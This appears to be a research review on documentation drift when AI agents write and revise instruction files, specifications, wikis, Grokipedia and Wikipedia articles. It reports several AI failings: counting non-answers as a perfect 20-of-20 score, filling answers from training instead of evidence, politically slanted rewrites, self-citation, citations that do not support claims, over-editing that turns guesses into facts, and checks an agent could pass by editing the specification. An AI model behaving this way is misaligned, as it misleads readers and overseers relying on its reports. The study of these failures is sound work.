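*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on three real stale instructions. Agents were given 22 bugs to fix over 732 runs, with each instruction left stale, corrected or removed. One instruction gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old path in 78 of the 80 runs where the line was stale. The command found no tests to run, but the computer often reported success because the agents had passed the command's output through another program. In 19 of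 Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the first check of the repaired code ran no tests.

The agents usually noticed within a few steps, found the right folder and fixed the bug, so a study that measured only success would have missed the problem. None of them corrected the instruction file. Sonnet needed only about two extra actions per run, but the extra work will recur in every later session that needs the command.

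### When the text is ahead of the code

Some documentation differs from the code on purpose. Ghimire and Damian also examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. They confirmed that the code already violated 33 of these rules when they were written, usually because the code was older than the rule.

One of these rules told agents not to use a certain library because the team was "actively removing" it. The code used the library in 132 places when the rule appeared and in 74 when the researchers checked. The rule described a plan that the team was still carrying out. A model told to make the documentation match the code could reasonably delete the rule, since 74 places contradict it, and the next agent might then add another use of the library.

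### Documentation changes that agents submit

Coding agents usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can review before merging them into the project. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 29,669 pull requests that agents made between December 2024 and August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code without changing any documentation file. The figure ranged from 48% for Claude Code to 73% for Devin.

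This is an upper estimate of neglect because many repairs and internal reorganisations need no new documentation, and the method can't detect comments inside code files. The study also has no comparable figure for people. Stronger evidence comes from the 90 days after each pull request. Only 24% of code files changed without documentation were part of a documented change in that period, compared with 48% of files whose earlier change had included documentation. Part of the gap reflects differences between projects, but a smaller gap remained within the same project.

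*Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents submitted 1,478 pull requests labelled as documentation work and people submitted 519. The original dataset held about five times as many agent pull requests as human ones, so these numbers don't show that agents favour documentation. The paper cites earlier work on the same dataset that found comparatively high acceptance rates for documentation changes.

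To see how much people revised the agents' text, Yamasaki and colleagues found 119 files in which a person made the next change after an agent. In 41 of them, the person deleted nothing. The study reports that 86.8% of the agents' added lines survived on average, but that average leaves out 17 files where people deleted more lines than the agent had added. If none of the agents' lines survived in those files, the average would be about 74%.

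A line's survival is weak evidence that it is accurate. It may remain because a reviewer checked it or because nobody read it, and the counts don't distinguish between these cases. They also don't show whether the agent wrote the lines that a person deleted.

### Instruction files mostly grow

Instruction files tend to grow as they are revised, whereas texts in the retelling experiments often lost material with each round. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 2,303 of these files in *Agent READMEs* and found that 59% to 67%, depending on the agent they were for, had changed in more than one commit. In a sample of 100 later commits, 66 added instructions, 32 changed existing ones and only 19 removed any. A typical change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while typical deletions across all the files were under 15 words.

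Adding a line leaves the older text intact, which protects it from drift but lets stale instructions pile up, and two of them may eventually conflict. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists such conflicts among common mistakes and quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude may pick one of the two instructions arbitrarily. The same paper describes "init fossilization", in which an agent generates the configuration file with a built-in command and nobody reviews it afterwards. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company projects in which 73.8% of such files had not changed since their first commit.

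Model-written instruction files don't seem to help much. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 programming tasks from well-known projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had supplied their own instruction files.

| Instruction file | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, well-known projects | −0.5% | +20% |
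| Written by a model, smaller projects | −2% | +23% |
| Supplied by developers, smaller projects | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in tasks solved was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models' files. A likely reason is that a model writes its file from the code, which the next agent can read for itself, whereas a developer can add information the code doesn't contain. Nearly all the files from three of the four models included an overview of the project, but overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

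The agents followed the instructions. When the file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. So an error in such a file will affect what agents do, even though the file as a whole has little effect on how many tasks they solve.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reported more favourable results. On 124 pull requests, an agent typically finished sooner and produced less text with an AGENTS.md file than without one. Gloaguen and colleagues used models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so newer models may also write better files.

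### Specifications written with models

In specification-driven development, a team and a model write a specification, and the model then writes the code from it. Agarwal and colleagues conducted interviews and analyzed 266 active public projects that work this way. Models drafted most of the interviewees' specifications, while people supplied the purpose and corrected the drafts.

An estimated 78% of the specifications described how to build the software as well as what it should do, often naming particular functions, files or library versions. Reorganising the code later can make these details wrong, even if users would notice no change. The interviewees added the details because they helped the model, but they also make a specification go out of date sooner.

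It is hard to tell how often models then revise these specifications. In the public projects, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were neglected. Many were records of a single finished change and weren't meant to be updated. OpenSpec, the most common tool in the sample, also moves each record to an archive folder, and the researchers' method lost a file's earlier history when it moved.

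OpenSpec keeps a separate specification of the current system and merges each finished change into it. This is the study's closest example of a reference document under repeated revision. Agarwal and colleagues could not establish whether any of the tools later checks that such a document still matches the code. One interviewee's checking command worked about half the time.

A stricter design, *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), blocks a code change if the specification no longer matches the code. This prevents the specification from going out of date unnoticed, but an agent could clear the block by editing either the specification or the code, and step 2 of the timeout example would pass. Agarwal and colleagues also note that if one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can enter all three.

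### What a program can check

Some claims in documentation are easy to test automatically, and others leave a program nothing to test.

| Claim | Automatic check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This function takes a server name and a timeout | Compare the claim with the function's signature, the list of inputs in the code | The timeout may be in seconds or milliseconds |
| This command runs the tests | Run it and count the tests | The tests may expect the wrong behaviour |
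| This example prints "Backup complete" | Run it and compare the output | Other inputs may fail |
| The timeout is 3 seconds | Look up the value in the code | 3 seconds may be the bug |
| No backup is ever lost | Test many cases | An untested case may lose one |
| The timeout is 30 seconds because servers need 20 to wake up | None from the code alone | The reason may be false or out of date |

Counting the tests matters because a command can report success without running any, as Mehtiyev and colleagues' runs show. Guarantees are harder to check than examples because they cover every case, including ones nobody has tried. They also depend on what the developers decided to promise, which the code doesn't record. If a program happens to return its results in alphabetical order, a model reading the code may document that order. Users will then rely on an order the developers never promised.

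Tools that repair documentation mostly start from the code. *CCISolver* (2025) uses a small model to find comments that contradict the code and calls a large model only to rewrite those, so the other comments stay as they are. The compact detector in Nguyen's *Larger Is Not Always Better* (2025) outperformed several larger language models by 4% to 11%. *METAMON* (2025) goes beyond the code and compares the documentation with what the program does when it runs.

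*DocSync* (2026), which has a model update documentation and then checks the result against the code, states the task as a formula:

D* = argmax P(D | C_new, D_old, K, ΔC)

The new documentation, D*, is the version to which the model assigns the highest probability given the new code (C_new), the old documentation (D_old), the change to the code (ΔC), and K, which contains the structure of the code and related passages from other documentation. None of these inputs directly represents what the developers wanted, so the model has access to that information only if the old documentation or a related passage records it.

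Still, including ΔC is a strength. A model that sees 30 seconds change to 3,000 milliseconds might notice the mistake, which it couldn't do from the finished code alone. This is a good reason to update documentation together with the code. Doing so also helps catch stale paths that projects otherwise leave uncorrected.

### Do models remove more errors than they add?

No study appears to follow the same documents through many revisions by models and check each time whether the text is still true. Ghimire and Damian come closest, but they followed a typical claim for only 1.7 months, checked only whether paths existed, and didn't separate models' revisions from people's. Any conclusion about whether the outdated text that models remove outweighs the errors they add is therefore an inference.

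One strong argument for using models is that people neglect this work. *LLMCup* (2025) shows a comment that developers updated by hand without mentioning that the function now returned a different type of value. The LLMCup tool, using GPT-4o, produced a comment that described what the function returned. A model can check every comment after every change, which few teams would ask of a person.

Ghimire and Damian's figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a model would have to be. In a manual with 1,000 claims that go stale as fast as the paths did, about 10 would become wrong each month, and at the usual rate of repair, people and agents would leave about 4 of them uncorrected. If a model fixes all 4 but rewrites the whole manual to do so, it must damage fewer than 4 of the 1,000 claims, or 0.4%, to leave the manual better than before. If it edits only 50 claims, it can damage almost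 8% of them and still improve the manual.

In Laban and colleagues' round-trip tests, strong models kept Python files almost intact but did considerably worse on other kinds of document. An error rate below 0.4% for a full rewrite of a manual is therefore hard to achieve, although updating a manual is easier than the tasks in those tests.

The estimate treats all errors as equally serious. A path that no longer exists makes an agent take a few extra steps, and the failure usually shows where the problem is. The 3-second timeout makes backups fail for customers with slow servers, while the specification and the test both indicate that the program is working correctly.

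## What happens in wikis and encyclopedias that models write and revise themselves?

Editors can test a software manual by running the software it describes, but they can check most encyclopedia articles and research notes only against their sources. Models now write and maintain whole collections of these pages, and also read them to answer questions and write more pages.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed one such design, the LLM (large language model) wiki, in April 2026. A system that answers questions from a set of documents ordinarily searches them again for every question. In an LLM wiki, a model reads each document when it arrives, compiles the content into linked pages, answers questions from those pages, and keeps revising them as more documents arrive. The model doesn't have to combine the same sources for each question, but a mistake on a page also stays there for the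 next question.

In *Retrieval as Reasoning*, Ming, Li and colleagues (2026) built LLM-Wiki, a system in which a model writes and revises a wiki. For each new passage, the model chooses up to five existing pages that the passage might affect, updates them or writes new ones, and adds links and source references. One resulting wiki had 5,825 pages, plus an archive of source material. Its page on John V, a sixteenth-century German prince, links to the page on his father, Ernest I. A model asked when John V's father died can follow that link and read the date, even if no single source mentions both John V and the date.

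The links help most when an answer is spread across many documents. On questions about the works of five Chinese writers, LLM-Wiki scored 55.4% when the answer required at least four documents, compared with 46.5% for the best rival system. When one document was enough, it scored slightly lower than that rival, 76.0% against 78.3%. Ming and colleagues attribute this to compiling sources into concise facts, which sometimes drops a fine detail. An LLM wiki can therefore lose information before anyone revises a page.

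### How an unsupported sentence gathers support

Suppose a model builds a wiki about the invented backup service. The model's only evidence on restore times is the vendor's March test, in which restores usually finished within 30 minutes and some above 10 GB failed.

| Step | What the model does | Pages with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compiles the test report into a page on restore times and writes "Every restore finishes within 30 minutes" | 1 |
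| 2 | Uses that page to write a recovery plan, which promises customers their data within 30 minutes | 2 |
| 3 | Answers a question about outages from both pages and saves the answer as a new page | 3 |
| 4 | Revises the first page and adds that the recovery plan and the outage page confirm the figure | 3, now citing one another |

Step 3 is a normal part of the design. In the template that *Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes, the model files reusable answers as new pages.

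Some arithmetic shows why step 4 is misleading. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source is nine times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One source raises the odds to 9 to 1, and three independent sources raise them to 9³, or 729 to 1. Three pages that all took the claim from one source leave the odds at 9 to 1. In the example the odds should be even lower, because the test report doesn't support the claim.

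After step 4, a check for contradictions between pages would find none. If the model later compiled a document about failed restores, the new page would contradict three old ones, and a model that settled disagreements by majority would remove the true statement. Only checking the pages against their sources would expose the error, and fixing it would be easiest at step 1, when there is one sentence to correct. How often errors spread like this in real wikis is unknown, because none of the studies of these systems followed individual claims from page to page.

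### The Error Book

LLM-Wiki has a component aimed at step 1, a file called the Error Book that records mistakes the model makes while compiling pages, along with their causes. One cause that Ming and colleagues mention is over-generalising from a source passage, which is how "usually" became "every" in the example.

The system turns each cause into a rule, such as not adding a fact about a person or company unless the cited source supports it. It then adds the rule to the model's instructions for later batches of documents. Every ten batches, it rechecks the affected pages and closes the entry if the error is gone.

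Ordinary programs called validators detect five kinds of structural error, such as links to missing pages and badly formed references. A model looks for the other two kinds of error, unsupported facts and contradictions between pages. Code repairs structural errors after every batch, and a model periodically repairs the content. Since one repair can cause another error, the code and the model take turns making repairs for three final rounds.

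Removing the Error Book lowered LLM-Wiki's scores on three sets of questions by 3.4 to 4.0 points out of 100. This is good evidence that the corrections make the wiki more useful, but it doesn't show how many false statements they remove. Ming and colleagues report that unsupported facts made up 6% to 13% of the errors the system detected, and contradictions 2% to 7%. These percentages don't measure how often the wiki is wrong. They probably also understate the share of errors that are in the content, because a program can check every link, while the system looks for contradictions only in a sample of pages.

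The test for unsupported facts compares a page with a digest of its source. If a model wrote the digest and made a mistake in it, a page that repeated the mistake would pass. The experiments also measured each wiki only after the model had finished building it from a fixed set of documents, so the scores can't show whether accuracy rose or fell over the many revisions involved. Ming and colleagues leave stale facts and large, frequently changing collections to future work.

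### Judging an edit by the answers it changes

A later system from the same group, which Ming, Li and Que (2026), in *WikiLoop*, describe, trains a model to make better edits. One role, the Builder, proposes an edit, and another, the Navigator, answers questions from the wiki before and after it. Up to three of the questions are ones the edit should help with. Another two are unrelated and serve as a guard against side effects. Leaving aside small penalties for long edits and poor structure, the Builder's reward is

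reward = gain on the related questions − 0.25 × loss on the unrelated questions

The gain and loss combine the correctness of the answers, the share of the needed evidence the Navigator found, and the resources used to find it.

A Builder trained without the guard made edits that improved correctness on related questions by 12.8 points, but the average loss on unrelated ones was 0.046 on a scale where a perfect score is about 1. With the guard, the improvement was almost as large, at 12.1 points, and the average loss fell to 0.016. An editor who tested only the question that prompted a change would have preferred the Builder trained without the guard, even though its edits did more harm elsewhere.

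WikiLoop's edits also made the wiki more faithful to its sources. Unfaithful entries affected 10.6% of test cases before the trained Builder's edits and 7.2% after, while gaps in the evidence fell from 28.9% to 17.6%. These are percentages of test cases, each of which pairs a question with an edit meant to help answer it, not percentages of the wiki's entries.

They also describe a single step. The researchers applied every edit to a separate copy of the wiki, scored it and threw the copy away, so no edit built on another. Ming and colleagues say lasting edits would let errors carry over into later work, but they leave testing this to future research. The reward also does little to discourage the Builder from writing a false sentence if none of the questions depends on it.

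### Keeping wrong claims or overwriting them

Saboia Moreira and Sweet, of the University of Notre Dame, designed their wiki to keep old claims beside their corrections. In one case study, two researchers and their coding agents were building a program to answer 20 fixed questions about a manufacturer from its website. The wiki recorded that the program had answered all 20 for each of two manufacturers.

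While testing a later version, one of the researchers noticed an answer that gave "Prior knowledge" as its source. The model couldn't read the page, so it had filled in the answer from its training. This led the researcher to audit the earlier results and find that replies such as "not visible on this page" had been counted as answers. Only 14 answers about the first manufacturer and 12 about the second were based on evidence. After the program was corrected, new runs gave 18 for each.

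The researcher could do this without repeating the old runs because the project had saved the reply to every question. If it had kept only "20 out of 20", the researcher would have had no unaltered record to check the summary against.

The template includes a checklist that requires numbers to come from real program output, not estimates. Saboia Moreira and Sweet present this as protection against errors like the one in the case study, but the program in that case did output 20 out of 20. It had counted the wrong thing, so the requirement probably wouldn't have caught the error.

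In another of their projects, a page included the claim that a design was too rigid to compete. Later experiments contradicted this, but the page stayed in place with a note pointing to the newer results. LLM Wiki v2, a different public version of the pattern, overwrites stale claims instead. Overwriting gives readers one current answer but hides how it changed. Keeping the old page preserves the history, but a model that picks up the old claim without the note may repeat it. The case studies can't show which risk is greater because each involved only one or two researchers and had no comparison wiki.

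### What happens when agents edit their own instructions

Agents can also maintain skill libraries, which are documents of instructions that they read before starting a task. In *SKILL-KD*, Shi, Dou and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write these instructions for a weaker one. Whenever the weaker model failed a task, the strong model proposed a change to the library. The change was accepted only if the weaker model then succeeded at that task.

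Even with this test, libraries deteriorated when the strong model had no access to the edit history. Shi and colleagues describe three kinds of "skill drift."

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case-specific drift | Each new case moves the same rule | A rule for reading numbers keeps units such as "10 mg", then drops units the question already gives, then changes again for currencies |
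| Skill bloat | Rules that fit only one task pile up | Spreadsheet repairs name particular cells, such as P6:Q6 |
| Destructive updates | A new edit overwrites useful instructions | Exact steps for calculating a tiered bonus give way to general advice to write working code |

Bloat leaves the older rules unchanged, so it resembles the growth of instruction files more than a change in meaning. In context collapse, one rewrite erases most of an agent's accumulated notes. A destructive update is a milder form of this.

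Giving the strong model the edit history, with links to the attempts behind each change, reduced the combined libraries for five kinds of task from 85 rules to 38 and raised the weaker model's average score from 58.7% to 66.8%. For spreadsheets, the library shrank from 50 rules to 6 and the score rose from 14.6% to 24.3%, which fits the explanation that bloat and overwriting are harmful.

The average is less convincing because about two thirds of the improvement came from one test of 124 mathematics questions, where the score doubled from 27.4% to 54.8%. The two mathematics libraries had five rules and four, so bloat can't explain the difference, and each score comes from a single run. Still, these libraries accumulated edits one after another, which makes the experiment closer to long-term maintenance than WikiLoop's isolated copies.

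### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is the best-known encyclopedia that a model writes and revises. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. xAI's model, Grok, writes the articles and chooses the sources. Grokipedia started with about 885,000 articles and had six million by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*.

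Most studies compare a single snapshot of Grokipedia with Wikipedia, which measures the result of a rewrite but not how changes accumulate over many revisions. If an article differs from Wikipedia's, Grok may have made every change at once, or a few in each of ten revisions. Distinguishing these cases would require a series of dated versions. A difference also isn't necessarily an error, since Wikipedia can be wrong.

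In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles within three days of the site's launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice that their content came from Wikipedia. They used embeddings to measure how similar the articles were to Wikipedia's, with 1 as the maximum score. The average was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for those without it. They point out that this measure can miss a single changed word that alters the meaning.

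Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that Grok was more likely to rewrite articles with many references and articles where Wikipedia's editors had recently undone one another's changes. Other things being equal, it was less likely to rewrite the most popular articles. They treated every article with the notice as unchanged, which is only roughly correct, since Triedman and Mantzarlis found public logs of Grok's edits to such articles.

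Some articles without the notice were copied from Wikipedia. For example, Triedman and Mantzarlis report that Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India repeated Wikipedia's text exactly, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Grokipedia's citations seldom revealed such copying, because only about one in 100,000 pointed to Wikipedia or its sister sites.

*LLMpedia* (2026) rated 79.1% of Grokipedia's claims as true, 1.8% as false and the rest as neither. The paper also presents a competing machine-written encyclopedia, for which it reports 86.0% true and 0.8% false. In February 2026, it found Grokipedia articles that had merged different people, including a politician and a basketball player. One article contained traces of the model's internal requests for information. The journalist Bill Adair also found many mistakes, but he credits Grokipedia with finding details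 in obscure parts of the internet (*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, 2026).

### Grokipedia's sources

At launch, Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources as Wikipedia did on the same subjects, but its sources were less reliable on average. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared them using a list in which Wikipedia's editors rate the reliability of frequently discussed sources. Sources rated generally reliable made up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations and 12.7% of Wikipedia's, while those rated generally unreliable made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. The list might favour Wikipedia because its own editors wrote it, but Grokipedia's sources also scored lower on ratings by outside experts. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources.

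*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles in September 2026, on the subjects whose Wikipedia pages had the most revisions. Grokipedia had 21.8 citations per 1,000 words and Wikipedia had 34.0. The share of academic sources was 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia, and the share of material such as social media posts and personal blogs was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia. These categories don't show whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

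Triedman and Mantzarlis examined nearly every Grokipedia article, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues chose pages that Wikipedia's editors had worked on heavily and probably sourced unusually well. Because the samples differ so much, the two studies don't show that Grokipedia dropped most of its citations in its first year.

In Grokipedia, a model's own output has also been cited as a source. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations with Grok that users had shared on the social network X. The article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cited one of these conversations for a statement about a food contamination scandal in 1999. In the conversation, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt, and Grok's answer included the statement. The statement may well be true, but the citation shows only that Grok had made it before.

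Such links made up roughly one in 40,000 of Grokipedia's citations, so this direct form of the loop was rare. The count excludes citations of websites that had published Grok's text without attribution. Grokipedia's claims can also spread to other AI systems, which had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026.

### Praise, conflict and political slant

To test whether Grokipedia's narratives differ from Wikipedia's, Hadad and colleagues mapped who supports or opposes whom in 395 articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The balance of support and conflict was similar in both encyclopedias for more than 75% of the people and organisations.

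The introductions differed more. A model labelled each sentence for praise and for emphasis on conflict. The two encyclopedias' shares of praising sentences per article had a rank correlation of 0.47 for US politics and 0.65 for geopolitics, where 1 would mean that both ranked the articles in the same order by praise. Grokipedia's introductions were more flattering and gave less space to controversy for several figures, including Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth. A rewrite can evidently change what readers think of people while preserving who did what to whom.

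*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) measured political slant in biographies. For each sentence, software estimated the probabilities that the author supports conservatives and that the author supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between the two. For example, Wikipedia states plainly that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia's version begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", which raised the estimated probability of a conservative author from almost 0 to almost 1.

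In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republicans had a biography that leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The average lean of 590 Democrats' biographies was practically the same on both. To explain this, Koch and Posztos used November's articles on 1,022 current and former members of Congress, whose votes place them on a scale on which negative scores are liberal and positive ones conservative. A straight line fitted to the results gives

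shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3. Biographies of politicians more liberal than that tended to move left, and the others tended to move right. The Democrats' average didn't change because some of their biographies moved in each direction. The software doesn't distinguish between sentences that endorse a politician's views and sentences that only describe them, so a longer account of someone's positions could produce part of the shift.

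### What is known about Grokipedia's revisions

Readers can't edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest changes for Grok to accept or reject. Hadad and colleagues collected 13,116 suggestions from the first four weeks, covering only 4,730 pages. Many of the people who made them concentrated on a few subjects, such as Elon Musk, Adolf Hitler and climate change. Readers were therefore less likely to suggest corrections for errors on less prominent pages.

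DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, reported in August that Grok had stopped deciding on suggested edits to Grokipedia, most of which it had once resolved within minutes, as ThePrint notes. Their sample contained 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages, according to PCWPlus' *Elon Musk AI-Wikipediája hónapok óta halott*, and Grok had accepted or rejected none of them after 24 April. PPC Land adds that 13,002 suggestions from people were waiting and that no article text had changed since that date. An encyclopedia whose text doesn't change can't drift, but it becomes outdated while readers' corrections accumulate.

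Revision has since resumed, at least in part. Монахова reports in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска* (RB.RU, a Russian news site) that the pages Grok had checked again included those on Barack Obama and Elon Musk.

Outsiders can see some of the changes to Grokipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which examined 1,394 pairs of articles, found that version 0.1 was much more verbose than version 0.2, so studies of the launch version may not describe the current articles. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study of 1.4 million biographies in which Wikipedia pages also changed, receiving more human editing after Grokipedia published a counterpart. Differences between two comparisons with Wikipedia made months apart would therefore reflect changes in both encyclopedias.

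Koch and Posztos come closest to measuring change over time, because they collected the same politicians' biographies in February and November 2026. Grokipedia seems to have rewritten some articles in March, yet the average shift for Republicans was 0.126 in February and 0.125 in November, and for Democrats stayed at about zero. The slant apparently dates from the original rewrite and did not grow afterwards.

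That is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because no article appears to have changed during at least three of the nine months between the snapshots. The study also doesn't count how many times Grok revised each biography. A steady average could hide changes in individual biographies. A measure of political lean also wouldn't detect factual errors such as a wrong date.

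## What have AI edits done to Wikipedia, and what do its rules now allow?

Readers of Grokipedia can only suggest changes, but almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and most edits appear without prior review. An editor with a chatbot can therefore put model-written text into an article within minutes. In March 2026, the English edition banned most such edits, whether they add new text or rewrite existing text. New articles may contain errors from the start, and rewrites can introduce errors into passages that were accurate.

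### How much of the text comes from models?

*TSM-Bench* (2026), which tests AI detectors on Wikipedia text, cites a 2024 estimate that models may have written roughly 5% of new articles. The share seems higher on the wider web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites one estimate that nearly half of a random sample of English web pages were mainly AI-generated, and another that 35% of newly archived English pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. These estimates are only roughly comparable because their dates and definitions differ.

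Such estimates depend on detectors, programs that judge from the text alone whether a model wrote it. A detector's sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it flags, and its specificity is the share of human texts it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true share of machine-written texts, then

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

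p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 6% of articles and catches 80% of the machine-written ones. If its specificity is 99%, the true share of machine-written articles is 6.3%. If its specificity is 95%, the true share is only 1.3%, because most of the flagged articles were written by people. This is why *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* treats a detector's score as a noisy measurement rather than a label.

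Wiki Education trains new Wikipedia editors, mostly through university courses. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, describes running all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. Pangram flagged 178 of them (5.8%), none from before the release of ChatGPT. Researchers later gave Pangram student edits from 2015 up to that release, without the dates, and it classified all of them as human-written.

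False alarms therefore seem rare in ordinary prose, although Pangram did produce some on bibliographies and outlines. Wiki Education acknowledges in *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), a mid-year follow-up, that it has no good way to measure how often Pangram misses machine-written text. Assuming Pangram never flags human work, the true share of machine-written articles in the original sample was 7.2% if it catches 80% of them and 11.6% if it catches only half.

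Detectors are less informative about edits to existing text. According to *WETBench* (2025), most studies assume that a model wrote the whole text from a topic and a simple prompt. An editor may instead ask a model to shorten a paragraph or make it more neutral. When participants in Wiki Education's courses used the writing assistant Grammarly for the smallest corrections, they never triggered Pangram, though Grammarly's more advanced features did. A change from "may" to "is" leaves almost no stylistic trace, so detector-based estimates could miss many of the edits that cause certainty distortion.

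### Do the cited sources support the new articles?

About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 checking the 178 flagged articles. Only 7% of the articles had invented sources, the problem the staff had expected to find. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning that the cited source was real and looked relevant but didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

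A reviewer who only checks that the sources exist would therefore miss most of the problem. Even if every article with an invented source also failed verification, about 60% of the flagged articles would still have cited real sources that didn't support the text.

林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes AI-written passages in the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* that cited German and French publications. Both publications existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different species. Most readers of an English article would have trouble checking either.

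A claim that fails verification may still be true if the model learned it elsewhere and attached the wrong source. The wrong citation is still a serious fault in a reference document, because the next editor can't use it to settle a dispute or correct a later change. The footnotes in the beetle article would have helped an editor no more than having no sources.

Wiki Education checked only the flagged articles, so its figures don't show how much worse those articles were than the rest. Students writing without AI also misread sources and misplace footnotes. They probably don't do so in nearly every sentence, but to measure the difference, staff would have had to check a sample of unflagged articles the same way.

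The flagged articles also came from models available up to mid-2025, but newer models still seem to have the problem. *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (Wiki Education, 2026) describes a September 2026 panel at which Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said that current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail when linking a particular claim to a particular source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said he had always found some unverifiable claim in text that Pangram flagged. His account is weaker evidence than the staff review, since a long text with a single bad citation would fit it.

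Sources can also be machine-written. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (November 2026) reported that Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 French-language news sites that the French publication Next had identified as largely AI-generated. The label applies to whole sites, so a model may not have written every cited page. If a model did write a page, checking it could confirm that it supports the claim in the Wikipedia article, but not that the claim is true.

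### What happens to existing articles?

There is much less evidence on how often models change the meaning of existing articles. Nobody appears to have published a figure for the share of model-revised Wikipedia passages that became less accurate. The available evidence is about the kinds of changes models make.

Wikipedia's neutrality policy includes a rule against stating opinions or seriously contested claims as facts. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models asked to apply this policy differed systematically from human editors. When asked to make passages neutral, the models made more changes than the editors did.

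Over-editing means changing more than the task requires. In a hypothetical example, an editor asked to remove praise from "the brilliant engineer may have designed the bridge" would delete "brilliant". A model might return "the engineer designed the bridge", which also removes the praise but presents a guess as a fact. If a human editor would change two words in a paragraph and a model changes those two and eight others, the model has completed the task, but 80% of its changes were unnecessary.

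The extra changes aren't necessarily errors, and some may improve the article, but they give a reviewer more to read. In the bridge example, the justified deletion also makes the unjustified one easier to overlook, because an edit summary such as "neutral wording" can seem to cover both.

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) pays people to translate and improve Wikipedia articles, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*. In a public spreadsheet, OKA told its contributors to copy an article's lead section, the summary at the top, into Gemini or ChatGPT and look for readability improvements. They were to use a suggestion only if it didn't change the meaning, and to check any new content.

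Those instructions are sensible, but they leave the hardest part, the checking, to the contributor. Someone who doesn't know the subject may not realise that "usually" was in the lead for a reason. The lead also summarises the rest of the article, so checking it may mean reading several sections and their sources.

Model-written text can also become the starting point for human editors. Pangram flagged some of the Wiki Education participants because the section they had copied from an existing article to improve was already AI-written. If the section's citations don't support its claims, an editor who improves only the prose will pass on the unsupported claims.

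### Translations and small editions

404 Media quotes Ellia Lebleu, an editor who co-founded a project to clean up AI-generated text, on errors in OKA's translations. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of French nobles cited a specific page of a book for the family's origin, but that page didn't mention the family. Other translations had swapped sources or gained unsourced sentences, and an article on the 1879 French Senate election had gained paragraphs based on unrelated material.

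Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list instead of looking for bad ones, so the errors were probably not isolated. But the sample was too small to give an error rate for the more than 1,500 articles OKA had published. It is also unclear how many of the errors came from the models, because other editors complained that some translators had poor English and did not read through their work.

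The working conditions may also have contributed. A job listing offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with an expected output of 5 to 20 articles a week. A full 40-hour week would allow two to eight hours per article, including source checking. OKA's president, Jonathan Zimmermann, said that there was no fixed quota, that translators were paid by the hour, and that some of the worst cases came from people working unusually fast on their own initiative.

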